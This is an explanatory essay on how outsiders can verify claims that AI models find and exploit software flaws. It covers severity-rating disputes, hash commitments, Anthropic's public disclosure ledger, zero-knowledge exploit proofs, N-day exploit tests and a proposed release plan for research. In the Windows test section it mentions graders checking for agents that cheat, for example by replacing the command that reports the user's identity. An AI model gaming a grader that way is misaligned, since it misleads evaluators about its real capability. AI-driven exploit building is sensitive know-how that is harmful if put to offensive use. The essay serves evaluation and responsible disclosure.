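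The firms work for Anthropic, but the maintainers of the affected software generally don't. The maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The low number is weak evidence against the reports, since maintainers are often volunteers with little time. Their severity ratings are better evidence. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

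The security firms agreed with Claude far more often, giving exactly the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project, which Claude cannot see when it rates a flaw. The groups also rated different sets of findings. Still, a reader who saw only the firms' ratings would have a higher opinion of Claude's judgement than one who saw only the maintainers'. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.)

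Attempts with other models have weakened the claim that only Mythos Preview could do this. An outside company got an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, to exploit a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives an attacker full control of a server. Carlini and colleagues note that the older model needed human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw by itself. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE has also reportedly repeated some of the discoveries with older, cheaper models.

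A team that already knows where a flaw is has an easier task than one searching a whole operating system, so these attempts are not exact replications. But they suggest that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits without help was more unusual than its ability to find flaws.

### Publishing a fingerprint of a secret file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. An author who wants to keep a file secret for now can publish its fingerprint today and the file later. Readers then calculate the fingerprint of the released file and compare it with the published one. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment.

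The method works only if nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, and the author cannot prepare two files with the same fingerprint and choose between them later. Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3-224, which produces a 224-bit fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint by brute force would take around 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer can make. If the file is short and contains only a score such as "13 out of 15", anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all the possible scores and see which one matches, so the author should add a long random string to the file before calculating its fingerprint.

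A matching fingerprint proves that the author had exactly this file when the fingerprint became public, so readers don't have to take the author's word for it. It doesn't prove that the file is any good, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could even be empty. It also doesn't prove that an agent wrote the file. Authors could publish fingerprints of a hundred traces and later reveal only the ten they like, unless readers insist on seeing all of them.

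The April 2026 article contains 15 fingerprints of reports and exploits, for targets including web browsers and a phone's lock screen. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to the matching document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. In mid-July, the article still had only the fingerprints, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has released any of the documents since. Readers can't tell whether any are overdue, because the article doesn't give the dates when the flaws were reported.

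### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic has since used the method on a much larger scale. On 22 May 2026, it launched a public ledger of its models' findings. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the company had by then reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. By November, the ledger contained 7,349 fingerprints, some of which Anthropic had opened.

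Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opened entry. The reader downloads a file with the details of the flaw, calculates its SHA-3-512 fingerprint and compares it with the ledger. The file names the project and the exact version of the code, and includes the technical explanation, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the severity ratings. It includes only a fingerprint of the proof-of-concept exploit, so an outsider can confirm the flaw by following the steps but can't run Anthropic's own exploit.

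These files also have no field for the prompt, the trace or the number of failed runs. Someone who checks every opened entry can confirm that the flaws are real, but not whether a person helped find them or how often the model would find them again.

The dates also need care. One opened entry is for c-blosc2, a data compression library. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), the company sent its report to the maintainer on 27 March, a patch came out the same day, and Anthropic committed to the fingerprint on 9 April. The ledger did not exist until 22 May, so unless Anthropic published this fingerprint somewhere else first, outsiders have to take the April date on trust. Even the April date is later than the patch, so the fingerprint can't prove that Claude found the flaw before the fix was public. The maintainer's copy of the report would be better evidence.

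Anthropic warns that its commitment dates come from internal records and can be earlier than the date it calculated the fingerprint. Authors can avoid this by immediately posting the fingerprint on a site they don't control, such as a public mailing list with a dated archive.

The ledger has still allowed an outside audit. In September, Garrity found that Anthropic's summary claimed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed entries marked only 202 as fixed. Patched flaws whose details were still secret might explain part of the gap, but Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully. He also found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of its own. It keeps the fingerprints of withdrawn and duplicate findings in the ledger, so it can't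 delete its mistakes unnoticed.

### Proving that an exploit exists without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove they know a secret without revealing it. For an exploit, the author and the checker first agree on the exact version of the program and on what counts as success, such as the program writing outside its own memory. Software then translates the program's steps into a long list of mathematical conditions. The author runs the program on the secret input and uses the record of that run to produce a proof that every condition holds. The checker can verify the proof but learns almost nothing about the input except that it works.

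In simple versions of the method, the checker sends a series of random challenges. If a cheat has an even chance of passing each one, the chance of passing 40 is 1 in 2^40, about one in a trillion. Practical systems are more efficient but rely on the same idea. The checker has to trust the cryptography and the translation of the program, but not the author. An error in the definition of success would still let a worthless exploit pass.

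The author could also prove that the same secret input fails on the patched version, which would deal with the kind of false success that Chen found.

Cheesecloth, a research system from 2023, produced proofs of this kind for old flaws, including Heartbleed in OpenSSL. The method still takes a lot of computation because the proof has to account for every step the program takes. A web application with a database and a browser would be much harder than a single program that reads one file.

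A zero-knowledge proof would add little to a study like the one of April 2024, because most of the software flaws it tested already had public exploits. The dispute is about whether GPT-4 worked out its own exploits. A proof about the exploit would not help settle that, and a proof covering every calculation inside a large model would take an extremely large amount of computation. The method is better suited to a researcher who has found an unpatched flaw and needs to convince a sceptical vendor or the public that it is real.

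### Anthropic's tests on patched flaws

Authors can make a result more convincing by designing the experiment well, even if they publish no exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn patches into attacks. ("N-day" is another name for a one-day vulnerability.) Their report contains no exploit code, prompts or traces, but it describes the tests in enough detail to answer several objections to the April 2024 paper.

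For the 18 Firefox patches, each model received the source code change, the affected component's name, the severity rating, and two versions of Firefox's JavaScript engine, one from before the patch and one from after. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up an exploit. An automatic grader ran each attack on both versions and counted a crash only if it happened on the vulnerable one. To count as a full exploit, an attack also had to read a random secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach, and to fail on the patched version.

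The Windows tests used 21 flaws from January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. The models had only the compiled programs and tools for analysing them, not the Windows source code. The grader rebuilt each submitted attack and ran it on a fresh virtual machine as an ordinary user. An LLM then read the trace and reran the attack to look for cheating, such as replacing the command that reports the user's identity.

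| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash through the patched flaw | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows: crash through the patched flaw | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

These are the best results from three attempts at each step. To see how often successes recur, Xiao and colleagues repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times for each flaw with three of the models. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. Xiao and colleagues didn't repeat the test for full exploits in this way, so readers know much less about how reliably the model produces them.

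This design gives readers better reasons to believe the results than the April 2024 paper did, but all the evidence still comes from Anthropic. An outside body could repeat the Windows exploit test for about $15,700 in model fees, the cost of Mythos Preview's eight successes. It would need Anthropic's permission, because the company restricts that model and switched off the safeguards on the public ones. Anthropic could also have published cryptographic hashes of the exploits and traces, which would have revealed nothing to attackers and would have let a later reviewer confirm that nobody had altered the files.

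### A release plan for a study like the one of April 2024

Suppose a university team has built a small agent that exploits one-day vulnerabilities. The team tested it on 15 flaws, five times each, with a rented model, and 30 of the 75 runs succeeded. The prompt doesn't bypass any refusals. The team wants to publish, but would first like to give the provider and the owners of unpatched systems some time to prepare. It could combine several of the methods as follows.

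| Part | On publication day | 90 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and dates of the runs | Nothing further |
| Prompt | Outline, length and fingerprint | Full text |
| Scaffold | Design, number of lines and fingerprint | Full code |
| Tools and reference documents | Complete list with versions | Nothing further |
| Targets | Containers with the vulnerable and patched versions | Nothing further |
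| Success test | Full code, with results on both versions | Nothing further |
| Traces | All 75, with exploits and prompt text blacked out | Full traces, except exploits that reviewers still consider dangerous |

Before publication, the team runs the agent another 75 times with web search switched off, which is the cheapest way to find out whether the agent depends on published exploits. The team saves every trace, including the failures, and posts a complete list of the files' fingerprints on a public mailing list. It then can't drop an awkward run without leaving a gap that readers would notice.

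If a team blacks out parts of a trace, the edited file normally no longer matches the original's fingerprint. The team can solve this by adding a different random string to each line and then fingerprinting each line separately. The random strings prevent readers from identifying a hidden line by fingerprinting common commands and looking for a match. The team publishes the strings for the lines it reveals and keeps the others secret. Readers can then check that the visible lines are genuine and in their original places, and can count the hidden ones.

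Next, the team tells the provider what it has found and what day it will publish. The team gives the full materials to two reviewers independent of both the team and the provider. They should start while the provider still offers the same version of the model. The reviewers read the traces of all 30 successes, run each exploit on the patched version of its target, and compare the blacked-out traces with the originals.

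The reviewers also rerun the whole experiment, which would cost about $264 at the April 2024 paper's price per run. Even if nothing is wrong, the new success rate will differ from the original 40% by chance. With 75 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 75), or 8 percentage points, so a result between about 24% and 56% would be unsurprising. If the reviewers got 10%, they would look for a cause, such as a change to the model or an error in the original count.

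The reviewers publish a short report with the paper. It gives the rerun's success rate with and without web search, the number of exploits that failed the patched-version check, and anything the reviewers could not examine. If the agent succeeds only when it can search the web, the team has to change its main claim before publication.

The team deposits the secret files in an archive with restricted access and sets them to open automatically after 90 days. To ask for an extension, it must publish a new date and a specific reason, for example that the provider needs two more weeks to finish a filter. The reviewers can withhold an individual exploit longer if many people still run the vulnerable software. Otherwise, the files open on schedule, even if the authors have changed jobs and no longer answer e-mail.
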